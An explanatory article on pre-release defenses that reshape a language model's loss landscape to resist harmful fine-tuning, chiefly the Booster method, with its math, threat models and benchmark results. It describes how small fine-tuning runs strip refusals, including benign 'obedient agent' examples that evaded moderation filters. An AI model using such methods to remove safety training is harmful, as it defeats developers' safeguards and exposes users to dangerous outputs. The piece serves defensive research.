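# Reshaping the loss landscape before release to resist harmful fine-tuning

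## What are these defenses for, and what is a loss landscape?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Before release, developers usually train the model to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. Any later training changes the weights again. Harmful fine-tuning is further training of a safety-trained model on data that includes, intentionally or accidentally, compliant answers to harmful requests. A short run can remove most of the refusals.

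Developers can apply some defenses against harmful fine-tuning before they release a model. These defenses aim to keep the model's ordinary behavior but change how it responds to later training, so that harmful training makes little progress, takes a long time or damages the model. Researchers describe these methods in terms of a loss landscape. A loss is a number that measures how badly a model fits a set of examples. If each possible setting of the model's weights is a point on a map, the loss is the height of the ground there. Training moves the weights downhill, and the defenses reshape the ground around the released model.

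### How fine-tuning removes refusals

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with the answer the trainer wants. For m examples with prompts uᵢ and answers aᵢ, training looks for weights w that make the following loss small:

L(w) = −(1/m) Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | uᵢ; w)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the answer. An answer with probability 1 contributes a loss of zero, one with probability 0.5 contributes 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 contributes 4.6. The formula treats harmful and useful answers the same way. If the data pairs a request for a poison with a recipe, training raises the probability of the recipe just as it would for a good translation.

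Updating every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory, so many studies use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. *LoRA* (2021) introduced this method, which freezes the original weights and adds small trainable matrices to each layer. A layer with weight matrix W₀ then computes with W₀ + BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. For a layer with n_in inputs and n_out outputs, an adapter of rank r has r(n_in + n_out) trainable numbers, compared with n_in × n_out for the full matrix (*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, 2023). With 4,096 inputs, 4,096 outputs and a rank of 8, that is 65,536 numbers instead of almost 16.8 million. Training fewer numbers reduces the resources needed for both customization and attacks.

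An early experiment showed that an attack needs little harmful data. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests with compliant answers, for less than 20 US cents. They then gave the model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade each answer for harm from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst grade rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, it rose from 0.3% to 50% after five gradient steps. Since the test instructions did not overlap with the training examples, the models had become compliant in general and were not just reciting the ten answers.

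The same experiments cast doubt on filtering the training data as a remedy. Qi and colleagues wrote ten more examples that contained no harmful content but taught the model to present itself as an absolutely obedient agent. None of the moderation tools they tried flagged these examples, yet fine-tuning on them raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of worst-graded answers to 87.3%. Even a single pass through Alpaca, an ordinary instruction-following dataset, raised the share from 5.5% to 31.8%. Neither case strictly fits the definition of harmful fine-tuning above, and a defense built against explicitly harmful examples may not cover them.

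Later models have been no more resistant to harmful fine-tuning. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) trained LoRA adapters on ten synthetic harmful examples, after which attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct succeeded 69% to 75% of the time across three benchmarks. Results for Gemma-2-9B were similar. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on 300 harmful examples for 20 passes, which raised the attack success rate from 0.33% to 96.92%. All five of their models ended above 96%. They took the training pairs and the test from the same benchmark, so memorization may partly explain these high rates. All these open models are also small by current standards.

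### Where a defense can act, and against whom

Most of this work assumes the two-stage pipeline set out in *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024). In the alignment stage, the developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with safe answers. In the fine-tuning stage, a customer uploads examples, and the provider trains the aligned model on them and hosts the result. *Surgery* (2026) divides defenses into three groups: those that harden the model during the alignment stage, those that constrain the fine-tuning or filter its data, and those that repair the model afterwards by perturbing its weights or internal representations.

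Huang and colleagues favor the alignment stage because a defense there adds computation only once, and the resulting model can be the starting point for millions of fine-tuning jobs. A method that works during or after fine-tuning adds computation to every job. Their own defense, which penalizes the progress of a simulated harmful training step, lengthened alignment from 0.54 to 1.86 hours and left fine-tuning time unchanged at 0.10 hours. How much computation this saves depends on the alternative. Lisa, the fine-tuning-stage method in their comparison, also took 0.10 hours per job, and its measured overhead was about 5 gigabytes of memory.

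The stronger argument for these defenses concerns published weights. A provider can filter uploads or repair a model only while it controls the training. Once anyone can download the weights, the only protection left is whatever the developer built into them. Open-weight models are a growing part of the field. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, China has embraced them, and researchers say that this is closing its capability gap with the United States.

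These two situations give two threat models, or sets of assumptions about what an attacker can do. In the mixed-data setting, the provider runs the fine-tuning and a fraction p of the customer's data is harmful. Huang and colleagues assume that the provider cannot separate the harmful examples from the legitimate ones. Their default test uses 1,000 examples with p set to 10%, and the provider makes 20 passes over them in batches of ten, for a total of 2,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001. The attacker controls little besides the data. When Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service, the only training setting they could control was the number of passes.

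In the open-weight setting, the attacker also chooses the learning rate, the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) and the length of training. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with full access to the weights, but excludes anyone with the budget to train a new model from scratch or to distill the released one (train another model to copy it). It also separates a "safety regime", where the aim is to prevent accidental misuse, from a "security regime", where attackers are motivated and vary in skill and budget. This distinction affects how to judge results, since a defense that adds a few hundred training steps may stop a careless user but barely slow a determined attacker.

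Developers have also simulated a determined attacker. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* described "malicious fine-tuning" of gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model, to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model still performed worse than OpenAI o3, a closed model. This exercise measured what a model can do after hostile training, whereas most studies of the defenses measure only whether the model still refuses.

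### Two losses over the same weights

The alignment loss is the average training loss on harmful requests paired with safe answers, and it is low when the model refuses readily. The harmful loss is the average training loss on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, and it is low when the model complies readily. Huang and colleagues write them as f(w) and h(w). Both are functions of the same weights w, but they form different surfaces. Lowering one loss often raises the other, but both can be high at once, as when a model answers every harmful request with gibberish.

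A made-up model with only two weights, x and y, shows the difference. Suppose the two losses are:

f(x, y) = (x − 1)² + (y − 10)²

h(x, y) = 5x² + 0.05y²

The alignment stage has brought the model to x = 1, y = 10. There the alignment loss is 0, its lowest possible value, and the harmful loss is 10.

The gradient of a loss lists its slope with respect to each weight. It points in the direction of steepest increase, so gradient descent lowers the loss by subtracting the gradient, multiplied by a number called the learning rate, from the weights. At the released weights, the gradient of the alignment loss is (0, 0). The gradient of the harmful loss, or harmful gradient, is (10x, 0.1y), which equals (10, 1) at those weights. One step of harmful fine-tuning with a learning rate of 0.1 therefore moves the model from (1, 10) to (0, 9.9). The harmful loss drops from 10 to 4.9, while the alignment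 loss rises from 0 to 1.01.

Curvature is how quickly the slope changes as the weights move. The Hessian, the matrix of a loss's second derivatives, gives the curvature in every direction. In this example, the harmful loss has a Hessian with 10 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the surface bends a hundred times more strongly along x than along y. The condition number is the ratio of the Hessian's largest singular value to its smallest. For a diagonal matrix, the singular values are the absolute values of the diagonal entries, so the condition number is 100 for the harmful loss and 1 for the alignment loss, whose Hessian has 2 for both diagonal entries.

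A large condition number can slow gradient descent. With learning rate η, each step on the harmful loss multiplies x by 1 − 10η and y by 1 − 0.1η. If η exceeds 0.2, x overshoots zero by more each time and training diverges. The strongly curved direction thus limits the learning rate, which slows progress along the other direction. At η = 0.1, x reaches zero in one step, but y shrinks by only 1% per step, and the remaining harmful loss takes another 35 steps to halve. If the curvature were 10 in both directions, one step at this learning rate would remove all the harmful loss. Rosati and colleagues state the general principle that larger curvature forces smaller stable learning rates, which increases the number of steps.

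The slowdown hurts an attacker only if much of the harmful loss remains in the weakly curved direction. If the model had started at (1, 1), the same first step would have removed 99% of the harmful loss, even with the same condition number of 100. The slowdown also depends on the optimizer, because common ones such as Adam scale the step for each weight separately and can undo much of a difference in curvature as simple as this one. In a real model, the Hessian is not diagonal and changes as the weights change, so the example illustrates a mechanism but can't be used to predict the size of the effect.

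Sharpness, a related idea, is how much a loss can change within a small radius of the current weights. Within a distance of 0.1 from (1, 10), the alignment loss can rise by at most 0.01, whereas the harmful loss can fall by about 0.96. The same point is therefore in a flat region of the alignment loss and a steep region of the harmful loss.

Much confusion in the literature comes from not saying which loss is flat. When the alignment loss is flat, small changes to the weights leave the model's refusals intact. The neighborhood in which random changes leave them intact is called a "safety basin". When the harmful loss is flat, a harmful training step has little slope to follow. *Antibody* (2026), for example, proposes an alignment stage that places the model "in a flat loss region with respect to harmful samples". A region where the harmful loss is high and its gradient is small is a plateau.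 "Flat" can also refer to either low slope or low curvature. In the example, the harmful loss along y has a curvature of only 0.1 and a slope of 1, so it is nearly straight but still goes downhill.

### How researchers score a defense

Studies in the mixed-data setting usually report two numbers, both measured after fine-tuning. The harmful score is the percentage of answers to unseen harmful requests that a moderation model flags as harmful. Fine-tuning accuracy is the accuracy on the customer's legitimate task, such as labeling film reviews as positive or negative (the SST2 dataset) or solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Accuracy matters here because a model too damaged to write sentences would also have a low harmful score.

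A customer might not notice that fine-tuning has made a model harmful, because the model can still perform well on the customer's task. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned an undefended Llama-2-7B on film reviews. Its harmful score was 1.3 when the data was clean, 33.7 when 10% of the data was harmful, and 61.7 when 20% was. Accuracy on the reviews was about 93% in both runs that included harmful data.

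Much of the data behind such figures comes from *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a collection of questions and answers. Its larger version has 333,963 annotations of question-and-answer pairs, based on 16,851 distinct prompts. The researchers took most of the prompts from earlier attempts to provoke language models into harmful answers and generated responses with Alpaca-7B, a small model. Crowdworkers checked each pair against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm, and could label it safe only if it posed no risk in any category. They labeled 55.36% of the pairs unsafe. Ji and colleagues also trained the moderation model that later studies use to compute the harmful score.

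This gives the field a common measure, but it has known weaknesses. The crowdworkers agreed on the safety label 81.68% of the time, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators had similar cultural backgrounds and that some categories overlap or contain few examples. With the usual 1,000 test requests, a score near 30 is also uncertain by about three points in either direction, so small gaps between defenses are weak evidence that one is better.

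A more serious concern is that Huang and colleagues take the defender's harmful examples, the harmful examples in the customer's data and the test requests all from BeaverTails, although the individual examples differ. The defender therefore prepares with examples that closely resemble those used in the attack. The choice of test requests also affects the scores considerably. When Goel and colleagues tested their five undefended models after harmful fine-tuning, the average harmful score was 85 on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, and 41 on BeaverTails.

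## How does penalizing a simulated harmful training step work?

Huang and colleagues' defense, Booster, adds one term to the ordinary safety training loss. Throughout the alignment stage, the developer simulates a single step of harmful fine-tuning, measures how much that step would reduce the loss on harmful data (the harmful loss), and adds the reduction to the training loss. The model thus learns to refuse while moving toward weights where a harmful step would reduce the harmful loss only slightly.

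### The experiment behind Booster

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of an aligned Llama2-7B on harmful examples alone and another on SST2 film reviews alone. During training, they tracked the harmful score and the harmful loss on both the training examples and examples the model had never seen. Steps on harmful data raised the harmful score substantially and cut both losses sharply. Steps on the film reviews barely affected the harmful score and slightly raised the harmful loss. The researchers concluded that steps along the harmful gradient, which they call harmful perturbations, are the root cause of the lost refusals.

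Gradient descent on a set of examples lowers the loss on those examples, so part of this result is true by construction. The loss on unseen harmful examples also fell, which is more useful to know. A defender can't know which examples an attacker will use, so simulating an attack is only worthwhile if the defender's harmful examples can substitute for the attacker's.

The film reviews are a narrower test because their answers are single words. Other harmless data can behave differently. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary instruction-following examples weakened refusals considerably. Booster simulates steps on harmful data only, so its objective doesn't address that kind of damage. Huang and colleagues mention a different design, in which legitimate training would raise the harmful loss enough to offset the harmful steps, but they leave it for future work.

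### The objective and its three gradients

With f for the alignment loss and h for the harmful loss, Booster looks for weights w that minimize

f(w) + λ [h(w) − h(w − αu)], where u = ∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖

∇h(w) is the harmful gradient and ‖∇h(w)‖ is its length, so u is a vector of length 1 in the gradient's direction. Subtracting αu is a harmful training step of length α. The bracket is the simulated-step penalty, which is the current harmful loss minus the harmful loss after that step. λ sets the penalty's weight. Huang and colleagues use λ = 5 and α = 0.1 by default, so a drop of 0.02 in the harmful loss after the simulated step adds as much to the total loss as a rise of 0.1 in the alignment loss.

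Dividing by the gradient's length fixes the length of the simulated step. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) combined Booster with a defense that perturbs a model's internal representations. They explain that this normalization gives α a comparable meaning across batches of examples. Without normalization, the step would also shrink as the gradient did, and the defense would simulate weaker and weaker attacks.

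Each update in the alignment stage has four parts:

1. Draw a batch of harmful requests with safe answers and compute ∇f(w), the gradient of the alignment loss.
2. Draw a batch of harmful requests with compliant answers and compute the harmful gradient, g = ∇h(w).
3. Move the weights temporarily to w − αu and compute the harmful gradient again on the same batch. Call the result g̃.
4. Restore the original weights and subtract η[∇f(w) + λ(g − g̃)] from them, where η is the learning rate.

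The method uses the harmful step only to compute g̃, then discards it. Both measurements use the same harmful batch because different batches would give different gradients even if the weights had not changed.

Huang and colleagues use 5,000 examples of each kind, in batches of ten, for 20 passes, which makes 10,000 updates. Each update needs three gradients where ordinary alignment needs one, so Booster roughly triples the time for this stage. Storing the extra gradients and the harmful batch takes another 8.5 gigabytes of memory. The slowdown varies with the setup. In *Antibody*'s comparison, Booster took 5.09 hours and ordinary alignment took 1.00.

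The simulated step is short compared with a real attack. In early training, Adam changes each trainable number by roughly the learning rate at every step. With ten million trainable numbers and a learning rate of 0.00001, an adapter moves a distance of about 0.03 per step, so a simulated step of 0.1 is about as long as three real steps, while the default test runs for 2,000. Booster therefore relies on the loss surface keeping its shape well beyond the region covered by the simulated step, and some later defenses simulate longer attacks for this reason. The experiments also use LoRA, so the gradient covers only the directions in which the adapter can move the model, and an attacker who trains all the weights can move it in others.

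### What the drop measures

The penalty is a difference between two heights, and the slope and curvature of the harmful loss largely determine it. Let H be the Hessian of the harmful loss and let c = uᵀHu be its curvature along the step. For a short step,

h(w) − h(w − αu) ≈ α‖g‖ − ½α²c

On a perfectly straight slope, the drop would be the steepness times the distance, α‖g‖. If the surface curves upward, the slope eases as the weights descend, and the second term subtracts what the step fails to gain. Three cases with α = 0.1 show how the terms trade off:

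| Length of harmful gradient, ‖g‖ | Curvature, c | α‖g‖ | ½α²c | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Reducing the slope from 2 to 0.5 cuts the drop from 0.18 to 0.03. Leaving the slope at 2 and raising the curvature to 30 cuts it to 0.05, which is almost as good by this measure. But the harmful loss then reaches its lowest point after a distance of about 0.067, and the rest of the step raises it again. An attacker who took a step half as long would lower the loss by 0.0625, more than the full step does. A small one-step drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean a gentle slope, and a defense that works at the step length used to test it may do worse at another.

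The drop can also be negative. With a slope of 0.1 and a curvature of 4, the formula gives −0.01, because the simulated step overshoots the minimum and ends at a higher loss than it started. The penalty is then negative, which slightly lowers the objective.

### Why the update needs no second derivatives

Training has to know how the penalty changes as the weights change, and here the exact calculation becomes expensive. Moving w changes the harmful loss at both ends of the simulated step, but it also turns the direction u, and the amount by which u turns depends on the Hessian. For a model with 7 billion weights, the full matrix would have 7 billion rows and as many columns. Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the step αu as a constant when they differentiate. What remains is the difference between the two harmful gradients:

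g − g̃ = ∇h(w) − ∇h(w − αu) ≈ αHu

The approximation works because the difference between the gradients at two nearby points is roughly the Hessian multiplied by the step from one point to the other. This method, called a finite-difference Hessian-vector product, estimates that product without building the Hessian.

*Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhang and Hu, 2022) shows that the gradient of ‖g‖ is Hg/‖g‖, which equals Hu. So, to a first approximation, g − g̃ is the gradient of α‖g‖, and subtracting it from the weights shrinks the harmful gradient.

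How much does the shortcut throw away? Working out the missing part of the exact gradient gives, to leading order,

−(α²/‖g‖) H(I − uuᵀ)Hu

where I is the identity matrix and I − uuᵀ removes whatever part of a vector lies along u. The α² comes from the geometry. Because u always has length 1, a change in the weights can turn it but not stretch it, and turning it matters only if the harmful gradient at the end of the step has some part at right angles to u. At the start of the step there is no such part. After a distance α, there is an amount roughly proportional to α, and multiplying by the length of the step gives α². At α = 0.1 the missing term is usually small beside αHu, but the division by ‖g‖ makes it grow as the harmful gradient shrinks. The approximation is therefore worst where the penalty has worked best.

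This also affects the steep, strongly curved case in the table. The reward for high curvature, −½α²c, is itself of order α², and the simplified update keeps only part of its gradient. In practice, Booster mainly pushes toward a gentle slope and only weakly toward strong curvature. Measurements in *Antibody* fit this account. Its alignment stage uses an update that becomes Booster's when the penalty's strength is constant. After this stage, the gradients of harmful examples were clearly smaller than after ordinary alignment. They were also smaller than the gradients of legitimate examples, whereas after ordinary alignment they remained large by comparison.

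However, g − g̃ strictly measures how much the slope changes along a harmful step, although Akram and colleagues describe it as a measure of how quickly the step can reduce the harmful loss. On a steep, perfectly straight slope, the penalty would be large but g − g̃ would be zero, because no small change to the weights would make the slope gentler.

The two-weight model from the previous section comes close to this. Its harmful loss is 5x² + 0.05y², and at x = 1, y = 10, each term contributes 5. With α = 0.1, the difference g − g̃ is about (0.995, 0.001). The update therefore changes x almost exclusively, even though the y term contributes half the harmful loss.

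### Earlier gradient penalties and meta-learning

Researchers penalized large gradients before anyone applied the idea to harmful fine-tuning, usually to improve generalization, meaning performance on examples outside the training set. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, showed that gradient descent implicitly penalizes paths with large gradients to some extent, because its steps are finite. They also added the penalty explicitly to control its strength. Zhao and colleagues added λ‖∇L‖ to the loss L of image classifiers and computed the penalty's gradient from two ordinary gradients, as Booster does. In one of their tests, on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, the penalty cut the error rate from 3.53% to 2.52%.

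Booster takes its second gradient after a downhill step. *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning* (Karakida, Takase and colleagues, 2022) compares stepping downhill with stepping uphill. The two give the same result for an infinitesimal step. They differ for a longer step because the difference between the gradients reflects the average curvature along the path, and the uphill and downhill paths are different. In the paper's image experiments, a fairly long uphill step gave the best test accuracy. This does not mean that Booster should step uphill, because an attacker will go downhill and the curvature on that side is the relevant one.

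Karakida and colleagues also found that, for a network with L layers, each update takes about 6L matrix multiplications with the finite difference and about 9L when differentiating through the gradient directly. The exact method is slower and takes more memory, but it is still feasible because, like the finite difference, it uses Hessian-vector products and never builds the full Hessian.

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a closely related method that minimizes the highest loss within a small radius of the model's weights. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) notes that SAM also drops a Hessian term from its update to save computation. Zhao and colleagues found that SAM is a special case of their method in which the penalty strength equals the step length. Gradient penalties are still used. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking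 in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies a finite-difference version to stop models from exploiting flaws in the reward they train on.

Booster differs from the earlier methods by penalizing the gradient of a loss that the developer wants to keep high. The earlier methods penalize the gradient of the same loss they minimize, so they can achieve both aims at a point where the loss is low and flat.

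Meta-learning, which trains models to learn new tasks quickly, used a similar simulated step earlier. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017) introduced MAML, which looks for starting weights from which a few gradient steps give good results on a new task, whereas Booster looks for starting weights from which a harmful step gives poor results. MAML's exact update also contains second derivatives. Leaving them out sped up computation by about a third, with little change in performance on an image-recognition benchmark. Huang and colleagues cite this work as the inspiration for their own shortcut.

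The analogy supports the shortcut less than it might seem. One explanation for MAML's result is that the kind of network it used is nearly linear over short distances, so its second derivatives are close to zero. If that were true of the harmful loss, g and g̃ would be almost identical and Booster's penalty would have almost no effect on training. MAML still has an ordinary gradient to follow without second derivatives, but Booster's penalty adds only the difference between g and g̃ to the update, and that difference comes entirely from curvature.

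A better justification for the shortcut is that the simulated step has a fixed length. Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, expanded MAML's update in powers of the step size α and found that dropping the second derivatives halves the term proportional to α. The same would happen to Booster if its simulated step were αg. The harmful loss would drop by about α‖g‖², whose gradient is 2αHg, but the shortcut would recover only αHg. With the normalized step αu, the exact gradient and the shortcut both have the leading term αHu, so they agree to first order in α.

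### Why the model does not simply comply

On its own, the penalty can favor a model that already complies with harmful requests. If a model gives every compliant answer in the harmful data a probability close to 1, its loss and gradient on that data are close to zero. Another harmful training step would barely lower the loss, so the penalty would be small.

In the two-weight model, the penalty's update moves x toward this solution, from 1 toward 0, because a bowl-shaped loss is less steep near its minimum. Harmful fine-tuning would also move x toward 0.

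The alignment loss has the opposite effect. According to *Antibody*, minimizing it forces the harmful loss to stay high. This is because the probabilities of all possible answers to a request add up to 1. If a model refuses a request in one particular wording with probability 0.9, each compliant answer has a probability of at most 0.1 and therefore a loss of at least 2.3.

In the two-weight model, the alignment loss is (x − 1)² + (y − 10)². With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, the alignment loss and the penalty balance at about x = 0.75, with y still close to 10. The harmful loss at that point is about 7.8, compared with 10 after ordinary alignment, and the simulated step would lower it by 0.71 instead of 0.96. The alignment loss rises only from 0 to 0.06. With λ = 5, the balance point moves to about x = 0.04, where almost all the harmful loss along x is gone. The alignment loss therefore rules out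 full compliance only if λ is small enough for the loss surfaces involved.

A more direct way to rule out compliance would be to reward a high harmful loss after the simulated step. TAR, which appeared about a month before Booster, does this with a simulated attack of several steps. Huang and colleagues tried a similar term and found training very unstable. The harmful loss exploded, and the model ended up repeating a single word whatever the prompt. Penalizing the difference between the harmful loss before and after the step avoids the incentive to keep raising that loss, because raising both values equally leaves the penalty unchanged.

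Measurements on the real model show the same kind of compromise as the two-weight example. Before alignment, the harmful loss was 1.582. Ordinary alignment raised it to 3.920 over 10,000 steps, while Booster raised it only to 1.736. Both methods brought the alignment loss close to zero (0.013 for ordinary alignment and 0.019 for Booster). Huang and colleagues call the low harmful loss "a strange phenomenon" and conjecture that the penalty changes how learning the safe answers affects the harmful ones.

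These numbers also suggest that the alignment loss keeps the harmful loss high in a weaker sense than *Antibody* implies. Training software usually reports an average loss per token. If so here, a loss of 2.3 over a whole 100-token answer adds only 0.023 to the reported figure. A model can refuse because the opening words of a compliant answer have become unlikely, while the rest of the answer remains about as likely as before. A model aligned with Booster can therefore have a low harmful loss and still refuse reliably. Before any harmful fine-tuning, a Gemma2-9B model aligned with Booster had a harmful score of 0.7, compared with 1.5 after ordinary alignment.

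The different starting losses complicate any comparison of how fast the two models deteriorate, because a loss of 1.7 has less room to fall than a loss of 3.9. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned both versions of Llama2-7B on data that was 10% harmful and tracked the harmful loss for 2,000 steps. The ordinary model's loss started higher but fell steeply and ended well below that of the Booster model, which declined slowly. This crossing is evidence that the penalty made the descent gentler, at least along the path this training took. If Booster had only moved the model partway down the same slope, its loss should have stayed below the ordinary model's throughout.

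## How much does the penalty help when a customer's data is partly harmful?

A slower fall in the harmful loss helps a provider only if the model also refuses more harmful requests after a customer's training. In the default test, the provider fine-tunes Llama2-7B on 900 film reviews and 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. Afterward, the harmful score is 33.7 for a model with ordinary alignment and 8.3 for one with Booster. Accuracy on the reviews is about 93% for both.

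Huang and colleagues ran the same test on three other defenses. Vaccine, which disturbs the model's internal representations during alignment so that it learns to refuse despite the disturbance, ended at 28.3. RepNoise, which pushes the internal representations of harmful text toward random noise, ended at 32.1. Lisa, which alternates between the customer's data and safety data during fine-tuning, ended at 23.7.

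### How the protection wears off

Huang and colleagues varied the share of harmful data and the size of the dataset. They kept the number of passes over the data fixed, so a larger dataset also meant more training steps.

| Examples | Harmful share | Harmful examples | Steps | Harmful score, ordinary alignment | Harmful score, Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% | 0 | 2,000 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
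| 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 2,000 | 21.9 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 2,000 | 33.7 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 | 15% | 150 | 2,000 | 49.3 | 14.2 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 2,000 | 61.7 | 25.5 |
| 500 | 10% | 50 | 1,000 | 13.6 | 3.8 |
| 1,500 | 10% | 150 | 3,000 | 63.9 | 20.1 |
| 2,000 | 10% | 200 | 4,000 | 74.0 | 33.6 |
| 2,500 | 10% | 250 | 5,000 | 75.3 | 50.9 |

Booster lowers the score whenever the data contains harmful examples, but the score still rises as their number grows. Most of the increase comes from the harmful examples, though extra training on legitimate data adds some damage too. With 50 harmful examples, the Booster model scores 3.8 after 1,000 steps and 4.8 after 2,000. With 200, it scores 25.5 after 2,000 steps and 33.6 after 4,000.

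A Booster model trained on 2,000 examples ends up about as harmful as an ordinary model trained on 1,000, with harmfulness scores of 33.6 and 33.7. By that measure, the defense doubles the amount of data needed to do the same damage. The ordinary model's score levels off at about 75, while the Booster model is still getting worse at 2,500 examples. This is expected from a gentler slope, which delays the loss of refusals but doesn't prevent it. Huang and colleagues call it a common weakness of alignment-stage defenses that models become more harmful as the harmful share of the data rises.

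### Other tasks and models

Booster does about as well when the customer's task is sorting news articles into four categories (AGNEWS), where it cuts the harmful score from 30.7 to 7.1. The paper reports two sets of figures for school mathematics (GSM8K) at the default 10% harmful share. In its main comparison of tasks, the harmful score is 14.8 for ordinary alignment and 6.4 for Booster. In an appendix, the scores are 23.2 and 9.5, and 14.8 is the score for ordinary alignment at a 5% harmful share. At least some of the mathematics results in the main comparison therefore seem to come from the wrong column, which would make Booster's benefit on that task look smaller than it was.

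Booster's weak result is on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions with answers written by GPT-4, where it lowers the harmful score only from 40.7 to 36.7. Lisa lowers it to 14.3 on the same data, although the model's answers become somewhat less helpful.

The data is a more likely reason for this than the length of training, since ordinary instruction-following examples can weaken refusals on their own and Booster simulates only harmful steps. Training length is still a possible reason, because the AlpacaEval runs make 100 passes over 700 examples, or 7,000 steps. But after 5,000 steps on film reviews, Booster still lowered a much higher score by 24 points. A run on AlpacaEval with no harmful examples would help to separate the two explanations, but Huang and colleagues do not report one.

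### A rerun on separate data

Huang and colleagues meant to keep their alignment and attack examples separate, but according to *Antibody*, the alignment, attack and test portions of their dataset overlap. If so, Booster may have performed well partly because the model had already been trained on some of the attack examples or test questions.

*Antibody*, a paper from Monash University, built three separate sets from BeaverTails: 4,972 examples for alignment, 4,986 for attacks and 699 test questions. It then reran Booster and ordinary alignment with 20% of the customer's data harmful. It averaged each result over three random seeds, except on AlpacaEval. The table gives the harmful score for ordinary alignment, then for Booster.

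| Model and task | Original tests, 10% harmful | Rerun, 20% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, film reviews | 33.7 → 8.3 | 36.3 → 14.3 |
| Llama2-7B, news | 30.7 → 7.1 | 34.6 → 15.9 |
| Llama2-7B, mathematics | 23.2 → 9.5 | 23.9 → 9.1 |
| Llama2-7B, AlpacaEval | 40.7 → 36.7 | 39.5 → 36.9 |
| Qwen2-7B, film reviews | 25.5 → 1.6 | 33.9 → 4.0 |
| Qwen2-7B, mathematics | 37.9 → 4.9 | 14.5 → 2.2 |
| Gemma2-9B, film reviews | 64.3 → 11.2 | 40.8 → 28.5 |
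| Gemma2-9B, mathematics | 26.4 → 2.3 | 32.1 → 22.1 |

The absolute scores are hard to compare because the rerun also used different test questions and, for most models, larger batches and therefore fewer steps, so the proportional reductions are more informative. For Llama2-7B at a 20% harmful share, Booster cut the score on film reviews by 59% in the original tests and 61% in the rerun, and on mathematics by 57% and 62%. The overlap therefore does not seem to explain Booster's advantage on this model. The poor AlpacaEval result also recurred in the rerun.

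The exception is Gemma2-9B, where Booster removed more than 80% of the harm in the original tests but only about 30% in the rerun. The higher share of harmful data in the rerun probably accounts for some of this drop, but Qwen2-7B was tested with the same increase and Booster still removed about 85% or more of the harm. Neither group explains the difference.

The rerun confirms that the protection wears off. With mathematics data that was 20% harmful, Booster's score rose from 1.6 at 500 examples to 9.1 at 1,000, 31.8 at 1,500 and 44.5 at 2,500.

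Some of the same researchers later tested Booster on newer models. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) repeat the figures above for the three older models, so their paper does not independently confirm them. They add mixed-data tests on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-4B, Booster lowered the harmful score from 17.5 to 4.0 on film reviews and from 15.4 to 2.1 on news, but only from 7.8 to 6.9 on mathematics, a difference of about six answers out of 699. On the other two models, they compared Booster only with their own method, BECON, so those results do not show how much Booster improves on ordinary alignment.

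All these tests draw both the defender's and the attacker's examples from BeaverTails. Nguyen and colleagues also attacked models with 100 harmful examples from a different source, Qi and colleagues' work, but they compared only BECON with ordinary alignment in that experiment. It doesn't show whether Booster also protects against unfamiliar harmful data.

### How sensitive is Booster to its settings?

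Booster's two main settings are the length of its simulated step, α, and the penalty weight, λ. When the step is short, the penalty's effect on each update is roughly proportional to αλ. Sorting Huang and colleagues' results by αλ helps distinguish a penalty that is too strong from a simulated step that is too long. All these runs use the default film-review test.

| Step length α | Penalty weight λ | αλ | Harmful score |
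|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 25.6 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 0.05 | 4.7 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 8.3 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 2 | 5.2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 72.4 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 5 | 23.4 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 78.0 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 77.2 |

The penalty works well over a wide range of strengths, but the results deteriorate sharply beyond it. Scores rise above 70, which is far worse than with no defense. They match the level where the ordinary model settled after the longest harmful runs, which suggests that hardly any refusals remained.

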